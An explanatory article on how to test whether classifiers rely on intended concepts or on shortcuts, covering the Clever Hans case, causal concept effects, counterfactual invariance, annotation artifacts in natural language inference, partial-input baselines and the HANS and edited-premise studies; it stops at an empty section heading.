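# Checking whether classifiers rely on the concepts humans assume they use

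## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on a concept?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as cow or camel, spam or not spam. The people who build one usually want its answers to depend on a particular property, called the intended concept. A classifier can give right answers without using that property if something else in the input is correlated with it, so a high score does not show whether the classifier uses the intended concept. Researchers often compare this problem to the case of a horse named Clever Hans, which gave the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) its title.

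Hans was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a schoolteacher, exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. He tapped his hoof to give sums, dates and the numbers on cards. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing him with cards that had numerals on them. Hans got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of 49 when nobody present could see the card. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when the questioner was out of sight and 89% of 56 when the questioner was in view. He was watching the questioners, who gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, mostly without knowing it, when the taps reached the number they expected. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the jerk.

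Pfungst also gave the signal on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort had the same result. This is better evidence than the blinders test because the cue and the sum indicated different answers, and Hans followed the cue. In blinders, an animal can fail from discomfort alone, although Pfungst noted that Hans did well in the same blinders once he could see the questioner.

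If a cue is only partly removed, it can also seem unnecessary. In 39 of 108 trials with an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, it was unclear whether Hans could see anyone. He answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual signs.

### Cows, camels and three different claims

Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, and nobody writes down the rules they apply. Developers collect labelled examples and randomly split them into training data and test data. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels in the training data. Developers then use the test data to measure how well the network does on examples it wasn't trained on. Both sets come from the same source, so a pattern that links inputs to labels in one will nearly always do so in the other.

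The network computes its output through a series of layers, which produce intermediate numbers called activations. To find out what information these contain, researchers train a second, small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the activations alone, such as whether a photo shows grass.

A standard example in the field is telling cows from camels, which *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) traces to 2018 work by Beery and colleagues. In a made-up version, half the photos show cows and half show camels. The background matches the label in 95% of the photos, with grass for cows and sand for camels. One classifier uses the animal and mislabels a random 5% of photos. Another ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand.

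| Test photos | Reads the animal | Reads the background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: background matches the label 95% of the time | 95% right | 95% right |
| Balanced: each animal equally often on each background | 95% right | 50% right |
| Conflicting: background never matches the label | 95% right | 0% right |

The classifiers score the same on ordinary photos, but they make their mistakes on different photos. Among 1,000 test photos, about 50 show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, and the one that relies on the background gets all of these wrong. Anyone who sorted the photos by background would notice. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes grouping photos by each combination of label and background, then checking the error in the worst group. This only works if someone has thought to record the background and the test set includes photos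 with the unusual pairings.

People make three similar-sounding claims about a cue like the background. The first is that the background predicts the label in the data, which is true of the photos before any network is trained. The second is that the network encodes the background, meaning that its activations carry information about grass and sand. A probe can give evidence for this. The third is that the network's decision depends on the background. This is usually what people want to know, and it does not follow from either of the other claims.

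Evidence from a probe can also mislead. Suppose the activations of the animal-reading classifier held only its verdict on the animal. A probe predicting the background from this verdict would still be right on about 90% of ordinary photos (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905), because animals and backgrounds usually occur together. On balanced photos, its accuracy would drop to 50%.

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green, so colour alone would have given the right answer 90% of the time. With enough training data, the network ignored colour, giving the same answer when they recoloured a bar and changed nothing else. Yet TCAV, a tool that uses a network's activations to score how much a concept matters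 to a class, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think this was probably because colour was correlated with class.

### Reliance as a causal effect

A classifier relies on a feature if its output would change were that feature different and everything else the same. Recolouring the bars made this kind of change. The definition is counterfactual because it concerns the classifier's output on a photo that nobody took, such as one of the same cow in the same pose and light, but standing on sand.

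Goyal and colleagues turn the idea into a number. In their model, concepts such as the animal, the background and the lighting, plus some random variation, produce the image, and the image alone determines what the classifier outputs. Take a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0). Its causal concept effect on the classifier f is

E[f(x) | do(C=1)] − E[f(x) | do(C=0)]

where f(x) is the output for image x and E is the average over images. The notation do(C=1), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that somebody intervenes and sets the concept to 1, leaving the other concepts as they were. Without the "do", the formula would compare photos that happen to have sand in them with photos that happen to have grass, and those differ in their animals too.

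In the cow and camel example, let f(x) be 1 for the answer "camel" and 0 for "cow", and let C stand for a sandy background. On ordinary photos, the classifier that uses the animal answers "camel" for 90.5% of the sandy pictures and 9.5% of the grassy ones, a difference of 0.81. Swapping the backgrounds while keeping the animals doesn't change its answers, so the causal effect is 0. For the classifier that uses the background, the difference and the causal effect are both 1. Someone who saw only the correlations, 0.81 and 1, might well conclude that both classifiers use the background.

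The swap is the hardest part in practice. The formula requires changing one concept while leaving all the others alone, which is impossible when concepts exclude each other. The result also depends on how the new images are made, since pasting a fixed picture of a car into a street scene is a different intervention from photographing the street with a car in it. For natural images, Goyal and colleagues had to train a second model to generate the altered versions, and they warn that this model can learn the same correlations and draw cars when asked for bicycles.

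An average can also hide reliance. Suppose a classifier answers "camel" for animals facing left on sand or right on grass, and "cow" for the rest. If equal numbers face left and right on each background, the effect of sand averages out to 0, yet changing the background would flip every answer. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state a stricter condition that opposite effects cannot satisfy by cancelling out. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the feature Z had the value z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, with exceptions of probability zero.

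Ordinary data cannot prove that a classifier meets this condition, because only one input from each such pair ever existed. The data can only be used to test for a statistical consequence of it. Veitch and colleagues prove that where the label causes the input (the animal in front of the camera causes the photo), an invariant classifier's answers must be independent of Z among inputs with the same label. A classifier that relies on the background fails this test, because it labels cows on grass as cows and cows on sand as camels. But the left-and-right classifier passes, although it is as far from invariant as a classifier can be. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) shows that the problem is general, and that independence in the observed data sets no bound on how invariant a predictor is. So a correlation between answers and background among inputs with the same label can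 show that a classifier is not invariant, at least when the causal assumption holds, but the lack of a correlation cannot show that it is.

### When a proxy becomes a shortcut

A proxy is a property that correlates with the label in the available data, so a classifier can use it instead of the intended concept. Grass is a proxy for cows because cows tend to live where there is grass. Other proxies, called annotation artifacts, come from the way people wrote or labelled the examples. A shortcut is a decision rule based on a proxy. It works on data like the training data but fails when the proxy no longer correlates with the label.

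*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the problem: go by the shape, go by the location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People would go by the shape. The simple network trained in the paper went by the location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer indicated the answer. Test pictures from the same source as the training pictures could not have revealed this, because all three rules work on them.

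They also propose a default, adapted from a rule in animal psychology, that we should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score. This seems the right way to assign the burden of proof, but it is not evidence that a model has taken a shortcut. In the coloured-bar data, for example, a shortcut was available and the network did not use it.

A more formal definition comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, who work on models that choose optimisation algorithms. Write C for the intended concept, Z for the proxy and Y for the label. Their condition has one part for training and one for deployment, the setting in which people will use the model:

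- in training, P(Y | C, Z) ≠ P(Y | C)
- in deployment, P(Y | C, Z) = P(Y | C)

During training, the proxy Z carries information about the label beyond what the intended concept gives, but during deployment it adds none. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on Z.

With cows and camels this looks wrong at first. Once the animal is known, surely the background has nothing to add? But a classifier never has the animal itself, only what it can make out in the photo, and C has to stand for that reading, which is wrong 5% of the time. If the reading and the background agree, the answer they share is right in 99.7% of ordinary photos. If they disagree, it is a coin toss. So the background does add something in training. On balanced photos it adds nothing, as the definition requires. (The all-conflicting photos are useful for diagnosis, but they are not a deployment in this sense, since there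 the background predicts the label perfectly, only the wrong way round.)

Because the definition mentions deployment, the same network can be taking a shortcut in one setting but not in another. A classifier that relies on the background will keep scoring 95% if it is only used on photos from the same pastures and deserts.

### Who decides what is spurious

Researchers call a correlation "spurious" when they think a model should not use it. In statistics, the word has the narrower meaning that the correlation is not causal. A correlation can be spurious in this narrower sense and still be useful for prediction. For example, the brightness of the night and the height of the tide both follow the moon, so a tide forecast could make decent use of the brightness even though neither causes the other. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that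 used a causal definition. More common objections were that the correlation would not hold on new data (126 papers), that the feature was irrelevant to the task (104), that it was linked to harm (80), and that a human would not use it (53). A paper could count more than once.

These standards can give conflicting answers about whether a classifier should use grass to recognise a cow. Grass looks irrelevant because it is not part of the animal, but people do use it. Geirhos and colleagues note that humans recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, though they suffer much less than networks when those surroundings are missing. Whether grass will still predict cows in new data depends on the data. No correlation survives every conceivable change, so somebody has to decide which changes count. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as dependence on something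 "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and leave the analyst to decide, for example, whether a film's genre may be used to predict its rating.

Most people would quickly settle on an answer for cows, but they have not settled on one for adversarial examples. These are inputs with a change too small for people to notice that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. In a well-known example, a classifier labels an altered picture of a panda a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the small changes alter patterns that predict the label but that humans happen not to see. Many researchers had taken the errors for glitches. The paper defines a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·g(x) is positive on average. It is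 robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an adversary picks the worst small change for each image. Useful features that fail this second condition are "non-robust".

To test whether such features exist, they took photos from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They picked a new class at random for each photo, altered the photo imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier put it in that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, a photo labelled "ship" might still show a dog. Then they trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photos with their true labels. It got 63.3% right, where chance is 10% and normal training gives 95.3%. Traces of the visible features might have contributed to that result, but a second version of the experiment largely addresses this concern. In that version, the new class depended on the old one,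 so the visible features systematically pointed to the wrong class, and the new classifier still got 43.7% right. According to Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, even groups that were initially sceptical went on to replicate and extend the findings.

This leaves open how many adversarial examples work in this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats some as using no such features and instead exploiting blind spots in one particular set of weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues allow for. Where the patterns do exist, researchers disagree about what to call them. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature, and that the objection to features people can't see has more to do with people than with classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues list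 the same patterns among the subtler shortcuts. Buckner asks whether they are real properties of the objects or something like a lens flare, which can help with prediction but is produced by the instrument. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that the answer differs from pattern to pattern, with some tied to features people recognise and others resulting from how the dataset was made.

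The definitions in use do not settle the dispute either. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions of a shortcut in the literature: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that an adversary can easily disturb. The invisible patterns are shortcuts by the third definition. They are not shortcuts by the first as long as the new photos resemble the old, since they also predicted the labels of photos that were not in the training data. People on both sides can agree about what the network does when the patterns change, but they disagree about what it is for. A classifier that sorts holiday photos can use patterns that would be a liability in one that has to withstand tampering.

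## How do datasets give away the label?

Annotation artifacts are proxies that people leave behind when they write or label examples. Some of the best-documented ones come from natural language inference. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be too), contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). The intended concept is a relation between the two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about the label.

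Much of the research used two datasets of sentence pairs, SNLI with about 550,000 pairs and MultiNLI with about 425,000. To make SNLI, Samuel Bowman and colleagues showed captions of Flickr photos to crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. For each caption, the workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. Workers wrote sentences for MultiNLI in the same way, but started from text in sources such as fiction, letters and telephone conversations instead of captions.

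One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". Its three hypotheses show common ways of doing the job:

| Label | Hypothesis | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make the details vaguer |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Add a negation |

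All three labels for these sentences are right. But many workers had the same habits, so across the whole dataset a word like "not" suggests contradiction whatever the premise.

### Guessing from the hypothesis alone

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how much the hypotheses give away by training a classifier on them without the premises. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

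They looked for the words responsible with pointwise mutual information (PMI). This compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

A PMI of 0 means the word carries no information about that label. With three equally common labels, the maximum is log 3, or about 1.1, for a word that only ever occurs with one of them. A word that appeared three times, always in contradictions, would reach the maximum by luck. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. The rare word's counts become 103, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to about 0.02. A word that appeared 3,000 times, always in contradictions, would still have a PMI of 1.04.

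The top words for contradiction included "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also included "sleeping", because it contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Entailed hypotheses had general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Neutral ones had words such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because", which add something the premise leaves out. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions, which gave an example premise about two dogs running through a field. The entailed example was "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick".

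Other giveaways are harder to foresee. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report that 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. Length is also a clue to the label. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words or punctuation marks) were neutral. About half of those with five or fewer were entailments, perhaps because workers wrote them by cutting words from the premise.

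Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets. Examples that fastText had got right without the premise became "Easy" and the rest "Hard". They tested three leading models of the time, all of which read both sentences:

| Model | SNLI: all | Easy | Hard | MultiNLI (matched): all | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
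| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The overall scores clearly overstated how good the models were at inference. But fastText scores 0% on the Hard examples by construction, so a model that gets 70% of them right must be using the premise or something in the hypothesis that fastText missed. Hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the artifacts, so the gap alone doesn't show that the full models use them.

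In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets, using a neural network instead of fastText. (The MultiNLI figures come from its development data.)

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
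| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Templates such as "X was sentient" | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | Software generated them | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| FN+ | Software replaced a word with a paraphrase | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| DPR | A name or noun replaced a pronoun | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ADD-1 | An adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
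| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

On six of the ten datasets, the network scored higher than a baseline that always guesses the most common label. Relative to the baseline's score, the gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where workers had written the hypotheses. On the other four datasets, the network gave the most common label every time.

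The reasons differed between datasets. In FN+, a bad paraphrase often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed. On SPR, the network scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for models that read both sentences. However, it could reach that score by using the fact that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. It would be odd to call such world knowledge a defect in the writing, but it makes a good score on SPR poor evidence of inference from a premise.

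### What a low score leaves open

These experiments are examples of a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the method in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples.
4. Test it on the reduced test examples.

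The third step trains a new model, so its result is about the data. A high score shows that the part of the input that was kept predicts the label, which is the first of the three claims about a cue. It doesn't show what a model trained on whole inputs would do.

A low score is much weaker evidence, because the label may be easy to read from the two parts together. To demonstrate this, Feng and colleagues hid the labels of SNLI in code words. They put one of three code words (A, C or E) in each premise and one of three others (B, D or F) in each hypothesis:

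| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so one code word alone gives no information about the label, but the two together determine it. A full model could therefore score 100% by looking up the pair of code words, without understanding either sentence. Baselines that see only the premise or only the hypothesis cannot detect the code.

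Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the original SNLI, where nobody had planted a code. Their hypothesis-only model, built on the language model BERT, scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%. The extra 4.5 points amount to 15% of the examples the first model got wrong, which would be labeled Hard in a split like Gururangan's. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise's last noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only model predicted "entailment". With "camera" added, the model correctly predicted "contradiction", and the most similar training examples were now ones in which children smile at cameras.

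Feng and colleagues regard the extra word as useless to a human reader, which seems too strong because people do tend to smile for cameras. Still, guessing from one noun is very different from comparing two sentences. The 2018 results already included another cue of this kind, word overlap, which hypothesis-only models cannot detect. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

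Some dataset makers still read too much into a low score. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, models given only the hypothesis scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. The paper concludes that the dataset requires reasoning over both sentences. The low scores are a reason to doubt that the hypotheses contain simple give-away words, but they can't rule out patterns across the two sentences that give away the label.

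### Language models as dataset writers

Sentences written by language models can also give away the label, so hurried workers are not the only source of artifacts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the SNLI workers' instructions and about a third of the premises, then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the hypotheses the models wrote. These classifiers scored between 86% and 96%, while the same kind of classifier scored 72% on the sentences people had written.

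The models also had habits, and theirs were more uniform. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. A third of the 133,629 training pairs should be contradictions, so that is more than a fifth of them. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found that ten well-chosen words were enough for over 60% accuracy on each model's data, while on the human data ten words were barely better than always guessing the most common label.

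The models shared some of the crowd workers' habits. A classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses labeled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly, a higher share than for other human-written ones. Checking the labels would not have revealed any of these habits. When Proebsting and Poliak inspected 300 pairs from each source, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. However, they used the models' raw output, whereas many dataset makers filter theirs.

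### Answers without the question, the passage or the image

A model that answers multiple-choice questions is also a classifier, with the options as its labels. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, it was right 83% of the time. On MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge with four options, it scored 39%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, where guessing would give 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong answers that were added for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written wrong answers are easier to tell from the right ones.

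Large reasoning models can do something similar without special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, showed twelve models only the answer options, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning included some shallow tricks. For a hidden question about exothermic reactions, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. One model correctly chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. The trick stopped working when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

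More often, though, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that made no sense or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success on partial input is not always a flaw. Reconstructing a question may take more skill than answering it. However, the written reasoning is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, and a model may have memorized a published test. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that the strongest models could reconstruct about 25% of medical exam questions from the four options alone, which could come from inference or memory.

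Models may also answer from memory when researchers withhold a passage. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), six frontier models answered questions about documents they were not given. They got more than half of the yes-or-no and two-option questions right, which suggests that they knew some of the answers from training. A benchmark can avoid this problem, at least for small models. Two small models failed the questions in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025), a benchmark built from biographies, when they did not have the text.

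In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. This figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses, and one of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. In a more convincing experiment, they trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the frontier models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

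A model can answer questions about an image or video without seeing it, either because it knows the subject or because the questions follow a pattern. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate the two explanations in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* by testing a text-only model before and after training it on other questions from the same benchmark. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. Its makers had generated the questions from templates, and the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". On MMMU, a college-level benchmark, training made little difference, yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, so knowledge seems the better explanation there.

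Whether a test finds a shortcut can depend on which part of the input it withholds. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 32,688 items in *ASTERISM*, drawn from 19 benchmarks meant to test whether models combine several images. Only 3.0% of the items could be answered from the question alone, so a test that withheld every image would have found little wrong. Another 21.2% could be answered with a single image.

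### Why deleting the easy examples can backfire

Deleting every example that a partial-input model gets right can replace one artifact with another. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain the word "no", of which 900 are contradictions, 50 are neutral and 50 are entailments. Deleting the 900 would make "no" a sure sign that the label is *not* contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues warned of this in their original paper, and added that easy examples often contain things a model ought to learn, such as that a dog is an animal. An artifact lies in how labels are distributed across examples, so it can exist even if no single example is faulty.

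One suggested remedy is to balance the cues across labels. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) does this by giving each training example a weight of 1/P(y|h), where P(y|h) is the estimated probability of its label y given its hypothesis h. Suppose "no" is the only cue and appears in 1,000 hypotheses, 900 labeled contradiction and 50 labeled with each of the other two labels. Each contradiction would count 1/0.9 times and each other example 1/0.05 = 20 times, so every label would add up to 1,000. However, a small error in a small probability can change the weight a lot. With the plain formula, a hypothesis-only model did slightly worse than guessing on SNLI, a sign that the weights had overcorrected. A smoothed version of the formula brought it close to guessing. But a full model trained with the smoothed weights fell from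 87.0% to 78.9% on SNLI and gained less than one point on each of two datasets made in other ways.

Deleting questions has backfired in at least one benchmark. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the best ending for a short text. The filtering was meant to remove questions that models could answer from the endings alone, and models that are only prompted do score lower on GoldenSwag. But a model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the endings scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

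Filtering can also remove far too many questions. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image, which left 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks. Two of these benchmarks have five options per question. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 49% of such questions (1 − 0.8³), so the filter would delete about half of a benchmark even if every question required its image.

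Brown and colleagues recommend removing questions in small batches, retesting after each batch, and comparing the result with that of removing the same number at random. They cut VSI-Bench by 54% with hand-written filters, which widened the gap between a trained model's scores with and without the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left the gap at 12.4, and automatic removal in batches widened it to at most 14.7. Even after the hand-written filters, the model still scored 32.0 without the video.

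## If the data contain a shortcut, does the model take it?

A partial-input baseline can show that a dataset contains a shortcut. To find out whether a model trained on whole inputs uses it, researchers need examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Two such tests in natural language inference, from 2019 and 2022, seem to support opposite conclusions. Their models are small and old by today's standards, but the disagreement is instructive because the tests target different shortcuts.

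### Models that followed word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI were using word overlap, and described three heuristics that a model might follow. The lexical overlap heuristic counts a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. The subsequence heuristic also requires the words to be adjacent and in the same order. The constituent heuristic further requires them to form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

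| Heuristic | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

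Few training examples contradicted these rules, so training did little to steer models away from them. In MultiNLI, the lexical overlap heuristic was right for 2,158 training pairs and wrong for 261. For the subsequence heuristic the counts were 1,274 and 72, and for the constituent heuristic 1,004 and 58. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to lexical overlap, the premise had a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could fit those pairs by learning a separate rule for negation and keeping the heuristic.

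McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS by generating 30,000 new pairs from templates. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but only half of the premises entail their hypotheses. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, one of the best at the time. All four got nearly all the entailed pairs right, but they mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test, but 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and object, such as the pair about the doctors and the lawyer. *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the test with BERT, which again did poorly, scoring between 1% and 10% for each heuristic on the pairs where that heuristic fails.

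HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI, and crowd workers got only 76% of it right. But they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so general difficulty doesn't explain why almost all of the models' errors were on one of the two classes.

The models followed the cue when it conflicted with the right answer, as Pfungst's horse did when it tapped to 14. However, every HANS pair contains the cue, complete overlap, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short sentence about doctors and lawyers would get the same scores. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is consistent with the heuristics, and the evidence supports little more than that. Complete overlap is also rare in ordinary data, occurring in only 0.6% of MultiNLI's training pairs, so a HANS score is weak evidence of how a model handles the rest.

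Changing the training data largely fixed the problem. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of the original number of training pairs, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. But when they left some sentence types out of the additions, BERT could pick up a new shortcut. It scored 0% on passive premises that entail their hypotheses, probably because the additions still contained many passive premises that don't entail theirs.

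Such counterexamples seem hard to get without templates. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) used an automatic rewriter to alter MultiNLI pairs following various instructions, one of which raised the word overlap. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites had complete overlap without entailment.

### Models that followed an edited premise

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models take the shortcut of guessing from the hypothesis. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SNLI, and it got 70% right from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences. They then chose test pairs that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting program had got right, since these were likely to contain artifacts. These pairs resemble the Easy examples of Gururangan and colleagues.

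For 300 of these pairs, they rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise she was walking the ox in a green field, which made the pair a contradiction. In the new one she rides it through the Sahara. RoBERTa, without further training, gave the new label this often:

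| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. A model that used only the hypothesis would have repeated its old answer every time. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 examples for a related task, in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa got about 75% of those right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

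So RoBERTa used the premise even when the hypothesis gave the label away. It is less clear how, because it could have matched "Sahara" with "desert" without working out who was riding what. The 42% is also a reason for caution, since neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or a cause, and RoBERTa may have learned that such sentences are almost never entailed. But each cell of the table has only 50 examples, and the two people who labelled them sometimes disagreed.

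The two studies are compatible. A model has to read the premise to check for word overlap, so it can fail HANS and still respond to an edited premise. The results with edited premises are evidence that models trained on SNLI don't ignore the premise, but they don't show that the models make sound inferences. Srikanth and Rudinger acknowledge this by calling use of the whole input a necessary condition. Failing HANS is evidence that a model's inferences are unsound, but not that it guesses from the hypothesis alone.

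### How a shortcut uses up the training signal

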